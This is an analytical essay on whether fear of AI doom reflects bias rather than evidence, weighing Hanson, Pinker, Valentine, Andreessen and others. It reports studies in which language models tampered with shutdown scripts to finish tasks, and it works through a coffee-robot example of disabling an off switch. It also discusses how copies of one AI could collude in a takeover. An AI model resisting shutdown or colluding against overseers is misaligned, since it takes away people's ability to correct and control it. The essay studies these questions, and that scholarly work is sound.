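# Is concern about AI doom driven by psychological bias rather than evidence?

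## The charge of bias and what it could prove

AI doom is the extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity by advanced artificial intelligence. A person's estimate of its probability is their P(doom), and someone who thinks it likely is a "doomer", a word often used as an insult. Estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, even among people who know the technology well. Some critics think the high estimates come from the psychology or social setting of the people who give them. The economist Robin Hanson points to fear of the unfamiliar, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people project human aggression onto machines. Others describe the concern as a cult or a panic.

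*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument behind the worry. Companies may build systems more capable than people at almost everything, perhaps quickly if the systems can improve themselves. Nobody knows how to state completely what people want from such a system, and training does not reliably give it the goals its designers intended. Whatever its final goal, a system would probably find it useful to stay in operation, gather resources, become more intelligent and keep its goal unchanged, a thesis called instrumental convergence. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and if it could out-plan its makers, they might never regain control.

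Critics dispute every step of the argument for AI doom, as the AI start-up Mechanize does in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It treats *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a canonical case and faults it for offering parables instead of evidence. The essay *Paranoia, cognitive biases, and catastrophic thought patterns* instead traces extreme doomsday narratives to the psychological predispositions of the people drawn to them.

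### Cause, reliability and truth

Someone who calls doomers biased might mean only that their belief has a psychological cause, which is nearly trivial because every belief has one. The critic might make the stronger claim that this cause would have produced the belief whether or not AI was dangerous. Or the critic might mean that AI is not dangerous. These claims need quite different evidence, and much of the dispute comes from people who establish the weakest and talk as if they had established all three.

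Rejecting a claim because of where the belief came from, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis called a common form of it "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor named Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis compares judging a claim to checking a sum. Speculating about what the other person wishes were true doesn't help, and somebody has to work through the figures. Asking what caused a mistake is worthwhile only after finding one. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis adds that the Bulverist credits himself with reasons but attributes his opponent's beliefs only to causes.

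Still, the cause of a belief sometimes matters to whether it is justified. If a woman decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, and we can tell that without examining its content. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of what philosophers call a debunking argument. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes something, and the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. Kahane is explicit that no debunking argument can show by itself that the belief is false.

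The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the process has to leave no room for anything that does track the truth. Kahane's illustration is Einstein, who might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician. This is no reason to doubt relativity. In the same way, a childhood full of science fiction may explain why someone first read about AI risk without explaining why they still believe in it fifteen years later. A person may also start out anxious, go looking for good reasons and find some, in which case the reasons now hold the belief up. (Unless the anxiety picked the reasons too. Then the debunker is back in business.)

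Debunking a belief by pointing to its psychological causes works best when only intuition supports the belief. It therefore probably does more to undermine estimates of the probability of AI doom than the argument behind them. People can reason about whether a system with a wrong goal would resist shutdown, and they can increasingly test it. But choosing between 10% and 60% for the whole chain of steps is mostly a judgement call, which mood could easily influence.

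### A worked example

Suppose a listener gives doom a probability of 5% before hearing any warning. Out of 1,000 worlds that look like this one to the listener, the danger is real in 50. Suppose also that a witness would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The witness would then warn in 40 of the dangerous worlds and 190 of the 950 safe ones. So 40 of the 230 warnings are correct, and a listener who hears the warning should raise the probability of doom to about 17%.

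A different witness might warn 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real. That witness would give a warning in 40 of the 50 dangerous worlds and 760 of the 950 safe ones. The danger is real in 40 of those 800 worlds, or 5%, which is the same probability the listener started with.

| Witness | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's P(doom) after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
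| Sensitive to the truth | 80% | 20% | about 17% |
| Partly biased | 80% | 60% | about 7% |
| Insensitive to the truth | 80% | 80% | 5% |

Proof of bias therefore means the testimony no longer counts as evidence. A listener who had gone up to 17% because of the insensitive witness's warning should come back down to 5%. This removes a bad reason for worry, but it is not evidence that AI is safe, even though it may feel that way. To end up below 5%, the listener would need a witness who is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, and it is hard to think of a critic who accuses doomers of that. The middle row matters as well, because most real biases are partial, and a warning from a partly biased witness is still some evidence of danger.

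This arithmetic does not affect the argument for doom, because a listener who can follow the steps and check the premises has evidence that does not depend on the witness.

### "Judge it on the merits"

This is the standard reply from the rationalist community, the writers and readers around Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, where much of the case for AI doom took shape. Yudkowsky (2008) gave a general version of it in *The Genetic Fallacy*, which tells readers not to expect good information about a technical issue from "sagely psychoanalyzing the personalities involved". Technical arguments come first where they exist. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but the dream no longer matters because experiments have since established the structure.

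The rule is a good one, but the same essay makes an exception that covers most of the people now arguing about AI. Yudkowsky writes that people do need to consider where ideas come from when they lack evidence as clear-cut as chemists have for benzene. He says they should give more credence to experts in fields that have earned it, and distrust speakers with suspect motives who can't offer arguments independent of their own authority. He calls this legitimate use the "genetic heuristic", following a suggestion from Hal Finney, one of his readers.

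Chemists can test the structure of benzene by experiment, but no one can test what a system far more capable than people would do without building one. Few readers can check even the evidence that exists. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay admitted to having no idea how chemists know that benzene is a ring, and to believing it because chemists do. Most of the public is in the same position about what training does inside a neural network. For them, the reliability of the people making claims about AI doom is relevant, because it is most of what they have to go on. Ballantyne (2015) makes the general point in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what anyone believes comes from the word of others, and that no one could finish checking all of it.

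Of the strategies Ballantyne considers for discounting a witness, the most usable requires an outsider to have good reason to think that some factor tends to distort judgements of this kind, that it applies to this witness, and that nothing counteracts it. An outsider could discount a father's view that his son played best at the school music contest, but perhaps not if the father is a professional contest judge trained to set favouritism aside. Ballantyne adds that the outsider must have looked for a counteracting factor, which people rarely do with opponents. In the AI case, technical expertise is an obvious candidate, though it also brings loyalties that could distort judgement.

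A forecaster's track record is better evidence here than a guess about their psychology. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a fair reason to give his forecasts less weight, though the reviewer points out that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

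Bias can still affect which arguments get made and how closely they are checked. Another commenter under *The Genetic Fallacy* imagined a company scientist who sets out to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect. The scientist works honestly and reaches the correct result, but spends nearly all the time on that one effect and misses a different one. A community that expects catastrophe might likewise produce many careful arguments for it and put much less effort into finding their flaws (a community of optimists could do the same with arguments against it). This would not make any individual argument better or worse, but readers would see a lopsided sample.

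### Valentine's stop-loss order

Replying to the charge of bias on the merits is hardest when the critic already accepts most of the case for concern. Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, is one such critic. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, he writes that there is a real concern with some sound logic behind it, and that he had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The desperate tone bothers him. His parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air and population collapse, and his father theorized that people who cannot face their own deaths project the fear onto the world.

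Valentine suspects a cause that begins earlier than the fear of death. In his hypothesis, many very smart people carry pain from infancy, before they had words or a notion of other people. They cannot say what hurts, so they describe the world as horrifying. When others agree, it feels a little like comfort but not enough, so the next description has to be worse. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

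In the discussion underneath, Valentine puts less weight on trauma and more on how ideas spread. He thinks ideas about AI spread through the community partly because of how much doom they forecast, and would do so whether or not they were true. His best guess is that the community exaggerates the danger but did not make it up.

Even if the trauma story is wrong in every detail, agreement within a close community is much weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest, because alarm can spread from one member to another. Two independent witnesses, each of whom sounds the alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, would move the listener's estimate from 5% to about 46%. If the second witness had merely caught the alarm from the first, the estimate should still be 17%, the same as with one witness.

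People caught in such a pattern would have trouble seeing it, so Valentine proposes setting a date in advance for checking. If 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in mid-2025, he argues, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. Commenters objected to the date. One said that most people they knew with reasonably short forecasts had 2032 to 2037 in mind, so an uneventful 2028 would test few of those forecasts. Another observed that a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will come, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be. Both objections seem right, and Valentine granted that picking a date was trickier than he had assumed.

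Readers objected more to the diagnosis than to the date. One found the trauma talk "too much like Bulverism", and Valentine answered that he wanted signs that could prove him wrong as well as right. Another commenter wrote that building a superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behaviour is dangerous, whether or not anyone held Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other worried researchers when they were babies. The commenter also found it implausible that a childhood wound would distort so many accomplished people's judgement on this one issue and leave the rest of their work sound. The commenter thought the debate already dwelt too much on psychology and should return to the object level, meaning the claims about AI themselves. Valentine replied that he hears almost nothing except the object level, and that this is part of what worries him.

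He argues that more of it will not help, because a community that is right about doom will have compelling arguments for it, and so will a community that is projecting its terror. A listener therefore cannot tell the two apart by how compelling the arguments feel. He is right about the feeling, but the point applies much less to evidence that outsiders can inspect. One commenter pointed to examples of AI systems misbehaving and to the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk, which many academics signed. Another reply pointed out that terror and danger are not alternatives, since frightened people can be in real danger. If fear has made their arguments useless as a guide, the question of doom stays open and the listener falls back on a prior, as with the insensitive witness.

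The trauma explanation fails Ballantyne's test because nobody has shown that the factor applies to the people in question. Readers of the post also easily came up with rival explanations. One proposed that the end of the world is a good excuse for not doing the dishes, and another that shared worry is a form of company. Commenters suggested ways to test some of this. One was to give worriers a standard mood questionnaire and see whether they feel worse after becoming convinced of the danger. Another was to look at what people choose to work on, since forecasting when advanced AI will arrive has more emotional pull than strategic value, while the reverse is true of technical research on how models work internally. The commenter who suggested this guessed, without counting, that emotion drives most people involved in AI safety.

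### Both columns

Every charge of bias in this dispute can be made against either side. Kahane notes that a belief and its denial can both have debunking explanations at the same time. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is unsafe, and a witness would say "it's fine" 80% of the time if AI were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. Hearing that reassurance should lower the listener's estimate to about 1.3%. If the witness would say so 80% of the time regardless, because the alternative is unpleasant or bad for business, the estimate should stay at 5%.

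Ballantyne reviews research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others much more readily than in oneself. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. Disagreement alone is enough to make people suspect bias. In one experiment he describes, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who supported it. Ballantyne warns would-be debunkers that if the same kind of biasing factor holds for them, the strategy of debunking will "explode in our hands".

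Anyone who lists the biases that push P(doom) up must also list the ones that push it down. One of Valentine's readers suggested that doomers may want a way to deal with mortality, and that everyone else may have trouble imagining large changes. Yudkowsky gives a much longer list of reasons why people neglect catastrophic risks. But nobody can tell the net effect from a list of biases without measuring how strong each one is and in whom.

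## Fear of the unfamiliar and the projection of human motives

Robin Hanson thinks that fear of AI is mostly fear of change, and that AI happens to be the change people can see coming. He starts from what he calls "othering", marking out a group as alien and therefore as something to fear or control. He argued in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023) that frightened people coordinate against whatever scares them by telling one another how dangerously different it is. Hanson observes that othering AI is becoming respectable, although most people now say they disapprove of othering human groups or even animals.

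In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson argues that we evolved to be wary of unfamiliar creatures because they are harder to predict and because groups of similar creatures often did well by favouring their own members. Natural selection also favours creatures that help their descendants, however odd those descendants turn out to be. But our ancestors rarely had the chance to help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, so they never evolved a fondness for remote descendants that might offset the wariness. Hanson regards AIs as "mind children" who would inherit humour, stories, markets and law from us, so he thinks the old instinct misfires when people think about them.

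Hanson's next premise, drawn from four decades around futurists, is that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. Usually they can dismiss the description as science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder because anyone could talk to it. He thinks something similar happened about fifty years ago, when the public got an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future and in effect rejected it.

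Hanson's last premise is that the future would be alien even if nobody built another AI. Human cultures are very malleable and have changed enormously over 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, which would leave our descendants more powerful than us and with very different values. People seem to accept this from their descendants but not from machines, and Hanson doubts that they can explain the difference.

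Someone could accept all of these premises and still worry about AI in particular, because values drifting over generations is different from everyone dying. Hanson responds by asking how sure we are that fast-changing human descendants wouldn't kill their elders. That is a fair question, but a greater risk from human descendants would not make AI any safer.

Hanson's evidence that othering drives opinion comes from recorded conversations about AI risk, which he summed up in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. People who feel partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and able to organise a revolt, and to give AI experiences less moral value. Hanson says these correlations would be puzzling if partiality were not causing them. They don't seem very puzzling, since someone who has concluded on other grounds that AIs will be deceptive and good at organising has an obvious reason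 to side with humans. Hanson himself grants that causality can run in both directions. He also admits that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange minds, but adds that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong", which applies equally to the people whose opinions he attributes to othering.

### Law, trade and the retirees

Hanson's argument doesn't rest on psychology alone. He also gives economic reasons for thinking that the fear is mistaken.

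He expects "lawful capitalism, with mostly gradual (albeit rapid) change". Innovation has nearly always come in many small steps, so he expects many organisations to supply many AIs of similar ability. Law and competition would push each supplier to make its systems behave. When a system misbehaves, its owner and the owner's customers suffer most of the harm, so they have reason to test it in unusual situations and watch for deception. The worst failures would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from shareholders.

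Hanson expects the same incentives that keep humans from banding together to seize others' property to restrain AIs too. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property, but he thinks fear stops them more than kindness does. They fear legal punishment and social disapproval, and they fear that a first grab would make a second one easier, with themselves as the victims. He does take seriously the danger of a sudden economic shift in which most people lose their wages and might starve, and he suggests insurance that would pay out from a global portfolio of assets if it happened.

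Retirees are a weak example because workers have their own reasons to protect them: they expect to grow old, and most have parents. No AI will turn into a human, so it has less reason to protect the rule that protects us. Hanson's point still holds in part, because an AI might worry about the next generation of AIs.

In the Quillette essay, excerpted in a forum post by Panickssery (2023), Hanson puts the probability of "foom", the scenario his own followers feared most, at "much less than one percent". In this scenario, one AI finds a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method, changes its goals along the way and takes over. Hanson thinks this requires too many unlikely assumptions, including that owners who closely test a profitable system would fail to notice this happening. A commenter under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disputed that assumption, saying that developers don't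 know what their models can do before training, during it or for a while afterwards.

### Near mode and far mode

Critics sometimes bring another of Hanson's psychological ideas into this dispute. It comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think about close things concretely ("near mode") and distant things abstractly ("far mode"). In far mode they use fewer categories and expect the members of each to be more alike. *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, by Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, reported four studies of this. In one, people sorted objects into broader categories when they imagined a situation in the distant future. Another tested whether people imagine distant experiences, good or bad, as less variable and more extreme.

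In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson applies the idea of far mode, the abstract way people think about distant things, to forecasts about AI. Researchers who were asked in general terms when computers will match people tended to say 40 or 50 years. When asked when most people will lose their jobs, they gave a figure about twice as long, although the two events should come fairly close together. Hanson blames far mode, which makes people confident in simple theories and blind to messy details. He would sooner trust a researcher who has spent 20 years on one hard problem and can say how little of it is solved. Far mode could also be used to argue that people imagine AI doom as uniform and extreme because it is distant and abstract, but Hanson doesn't quite make that argument.

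In 2019 he estimated at least a century, perhaps several. Seven years later, that looks much less accurate than the forecasts of 40 or 50 years he was correcting. Even if abstraction distorted the general forecasts, focusing on the obstacles seems to have led to a larger error.

Hanson also says in passing, in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, that we see "others" in a more far mode. This could explain why people imagine AIs as all alike, but not why they find them frightening. His other claims make the fear harder to explain. If plausible detail scares people and vagueness reassures them, the abstraction of far mode should keep them calm. Yet in Quillette he writes that our fears "expand to fill the vacuum" left by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. On his account, then, people can be frightened by knowing either more or less about the future. An explanation that covers both cases needs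 a way to predict which one applies.

Fear may be greatest when people know enough to take a technology seriously but not enough to picture living with it. If so, it should fade among people who deal with AI every day, and some of it may have. But Järviniemi (2024), in *Near-mode thinking on AI*, describes moving from abstract "far mode" to concrete "near mode" by working on practical safety problems, such as designing the exact tests that would show whether a new model is capable enough to worry about. The work changed how he thinks about the risks, but it did not lead him to conclude that they had only seemed real because he was thinking about them abstractly. Employees of AI companies, who work close to the technology, have also called for a slower pace. People in these jobs may have been worried before they took them, so this is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity, but it is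 not what one would expect if unfamiliarity caused most of the fear.

### Which differences are worth fearing

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (January 2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith turns Hanson's charge into a short argument. The first premise is that worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. The second premise is that both beliefs are false. The conclusion is that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. This conclusion depends on the second premise, which is a claim about AI rather than about anyone's psychology.

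Carlsmith points out that committed doomers such as Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs, at least those that can feel, and don't mind that AIs would run on silicon. He also argues that fear of difference isn't always prejudice. If Bob differs from you in that he likes to murder people, it makes sense to keep power away from him.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly on the middle step. Hanson says AIs will think roughly as humans do because people will build them to fill jobs designed for humans. But a system can do a human's job without having human values, and training it for the job may not produce them. Hanson also assumes that laws and social pressure will keep protecting humans after AIs hold most of the hard power. Carlsmith thinks this misses much of what doomers are worried about, and he is right. Hanson's workers leave the retirees alone partly because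 other people would stop them, and the dispute is over who would stop the AIs.

Carlsmith is more sympathetic to Hanson's claim that future humans will hold values that would horrify us even if we fully understood them. If Hanson is right, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more influence over it, and no reason to relax about AI. People often reply that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't lock in their values. Carlsmith answers that everyone is glad to have the values they have, so our gladness proves nothing. A better question is whether Aristotle would be glad too after hearing the case against slavery. Perhaps Aristotle would, but Hanson can't easily say so, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. Even so, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about deciding what future minds should value, and thinks people who work on AI alignment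 should too.

The first comment under Carlsmith's essay defends a part of Hanson's complaint about othering that the essay left out, which is that doomers treat AIs as a single bloc. The commenter notes that smart people could unite against everyone else but don't, because they have no common cause, and AIs might not have one either. An AI that plotted a takeover would have to tell others, and each one it told could expose the plan. An AI that humans had trained to catch deception would have no particular reason to switch sides just because the deceiver was also an AI.

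This is the most useful point in the othering charge because it identifies a specific assumption in many takeover stories that could be wrong. Another commenter replied that the point assumes many reliably aligned AIs, and that without them the result might look much the same to us even if the AIs never united. Many of the AIs would also be copies of one model, which could make it easier for them to conspire than for strangers, because a copy can guess whether another would reveal the plan by considering what it would do itself.

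### Alpha males and the coffee robot

Steven Pinker argues that doomers project "alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, which doesn't determine what the end is. Humans are both clever and competitive because natural selection made them so, but engineers could design a clever machine that has no desire to rule anyone.

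In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans evolved a drive for dominance along with their intelligence because dominance brought advantages in ancestral groups. They argue that AI did not evolve under those conditions, so it has no survival instinct on which to build such a drive.

Pinker thinks the imagined machine is too much like a man, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it is not enough like a person. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she criticises the picture of a superintelligence that has a computer's speed and precision but no common sense, and that pursues its goal regardless of what anyone meant. She writes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and culture that shape human thinking. She and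 Pinker are describing different mistakes, so they could both be right, but about different doomers.

People who worry about AI doom already accept that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Commenters under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quoted Pinker's phrase about "an alpha-male lust for domination" and wondered whether he had ever read about instrumental convergence, a thesis that doesn't assume any such drive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being shut off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

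Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, assuming that doing so carries no penalty. A robot that picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch, though it has no fear of death or desire for power.

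When LeCun and Zador argued with Russell online in 2019, LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would leave the robot designed that way. The engineer can add a penalty for touching the switch. This works in the example, where a penalty of 0.2 lowers the score for disabling the switch to 0.8, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rises to 50%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.5, and the robot disables it again. The penalty has to be large enough for every situation and cover every way of preventing a shutdown, including talking the person out of it. Also, nobody writes down a large neural network's goals as a formula.

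Hanson instead replies that capable AIs may not become goal-pursuing agents and could remain tools. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Panickssery's post, thought the danger lay between tools and agents. He pictured AIs as henchmen, independent enough to do great damage on someone's orders but not wise enough to know when to stop.

### Do trained models resist shutdown?

Researchers have tested real systems with a version of the coffee robot's choice. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer, and partway through warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model could allow the shutdown or tamper with the script that carried it out. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes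 tampered with it even when instructed not to interfere. Under some conditions the tampering rate reached 97%. In an earlier round of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 tampered in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

The rates depended heavily on wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reran the earlier setup in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and concluded from Gemini's reasoning that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

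So the experiment is poor evidence that these models care about their own survival. It is rather better evidence for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on their caring about it. A model that disables its off switch to finish some sums is doing what the coffee robot does. The clearer instruction shows that developers could fix the problem in this case, but not that they could fix it in a system that understood the instruction and had learned some other goal. Neither result supports the idea that the fear of such behaviour comes only from projecting male ambition onto machines.

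### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with close ties to the rationalist community, quarreled over much of this. On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. In another post that day, he accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

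Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he compares himself to a duellist who fires into the ground, and calls formal debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He apologises for any unintended offence, says he admires Alexander immensely, and denies ever calling him names such as "paranoid". But he stands by "preposterous" because he had applied it to the scenarios, and he writes that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

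That distinction is sound, but Pinker's alpha-male charge includes both kinds of claim. He argues that intelligence doesn't entail a wish to dominate, and he also says that doomers believe otherwise because they project their own psychology. His argument about minds doesn't depend on this diagnosis of the doomers.

Alexander replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but says that this was never his purpose. He considers Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and promises to address the arguments first and Pinker's honour afterwards. He begins with Pinker's claim that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience, whereas any real intelligence is a mechanism that is good at some problems and limited by what it can learn from observation and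 experiment. Alexander answers that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

Alexander then says that Pinker has doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 both joined an online argument about whether larger models would stop failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander said they would, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could later solve that problem. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the AI of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander contrasts this with an internal OpenAI model that recently solved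 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

An opponent made this selection, and doubting exponential improvement is different from predicting no improvement. Still, Pinker was wrong about what larger models could do, which is a reason to trust his intuitions about the limits of AI less. That error doesn't undermine his claim about motives, because a machine can become extremely capable without wanting to harm anyone.

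Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on November 23. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that the forecast had named 2027 as the most likely year, though the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. Pinker chose a suitably lurid passage, but it is a poor example of projected dominance. The AI in the story kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels, which is another case of instrumental convergence.

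Pinker also objected to the odds, calling them "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice. Robbins reports that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it, but disagree about whether anyone should worry that the machines might suffer. Pinker calls that concern "depraved", while Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside the model and compares sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. If fear of AI came from othering, as Hanson believes, one would expect Alexander, the more frightened of the two, to be the one who dismissed concern for the machines.

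## Panic, religion and money as explanations

Hanson and Pinker attribute fear of AI to human psychology, while other critics attribute it to the believer's surroundings: newspapers that profit from alarm, a subculture that resembles a church, or an employer with something to sell.

### A long record of false alarms

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made nearly all of these charges in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy society or the world. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of such alarms from past decades. He grants that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern. But he thinks panic inflates the concern until serious problems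 become harder to deal with. Effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, make the charge with a one-word insult, "decel", short for "decelerationist".

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that a technopanic grows as news outlets compete for readers, which gives each outlet a reason to print something more outlandish than the last. By June 2023, the cover of *Time* carried the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". They write that the signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language, references to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the controls' downsides. They also concede that calling a reaction a technopanic doesn't make the technology harmless.

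Competition for headlines probably explains why the public heard so much about extinction in 2023, but it explains much less about why researchers who knew the technical arguments believed them. The signs are also a weak test, because a correct warning could have the same tone and lead to the same demands. One of the examples of extreme rhetoric is the physicist Max Tegmark's rather calm statement of the argument for doom. He wrote that superintelligence would probably drive us extinct because it was competent and had misaligned goals, not because it had turned evil.

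Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. There are plenty of candidates. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would poison people, and in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. A collection of false alarms can't tell anyone what share of alarms are false. (Jacobs is no doomer. He sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.)

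Andreessen could answer that every past alarm about human extinction has been false. That is a reason to start from a low probability, but it is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an alarm that came true. Most past panics also concerned things like bicycles and radios, which nobody expected to pursue goals of their own. The dispute is about whether AI will. Andreessen says it won't, because AI isn't alive and can't want things any more than a toaster can. But Russell's coffee robot isn't alive either, and disabling its off switch would still help it fetch the coffee.

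### Robes at the door

Andreessen also calls AI risk a cult. He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform everything, and inserts AI doomers and airstrikes on data centres. The reward that millenarians expect in a purified world is hard to fit into this comparison. Andreessen has to suggest that doomers will be "at least acknowledged to have been correct all along", but nobody would survive to acknowledge them if Yudkowsky is right.

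The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had made a funnier and better case seven years earlier in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the "inside view" examines their arguments and may be completely convinced after an hour. Someone who takes the "outside view" notices the robes, the remote compound and the speaking in unison, and concludes that this is a cult. Cegłowski also rejects the arguments for superintelligence on the inside view, but he thinks the outside view should make people hesitate even if they find those arguments persuasive. In his account, believers imagine building an all-powerful mind that will be either benevolent or the Devil. They feel great urgency, they need money, and by his count they have four routes to immortality.

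He has a personal reason for distrusting persuasive arguments. In his twenties he used to drive home through a dark forest listening to a radio show about the paranormal, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Someone so easily persuaded is right to give little weight to how convincing an argument feels.

The problem with the outside view is that its answer depends on who holds the belief at the time. In 2016 the believers a sceptic could see were a philosopher with a book, some billionaires and a lot of bloggers. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that in September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". Ball thinks such deference to insiders is the problem, and successful religions do win over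 distinguished people. Still, a sceptic who judges the belief by who holds it has to take Hinton's view into account.

Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it by experiment. That was fair in 2016, but researchers now run experiments such as the shutdown tests. The story that opens his talk supports the inside view. In 1945 someone at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire, which must have sounded mad. The physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

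### Ancestry

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci found the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypse in the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil: a flawed world, an imminent transformation, and a new life in perfected bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil meant minds running on computers. Both men were enthusiasts, so the pattern fits hope at least as well as fear. Andreessen's own optimism can sound religious too, as when he promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love".

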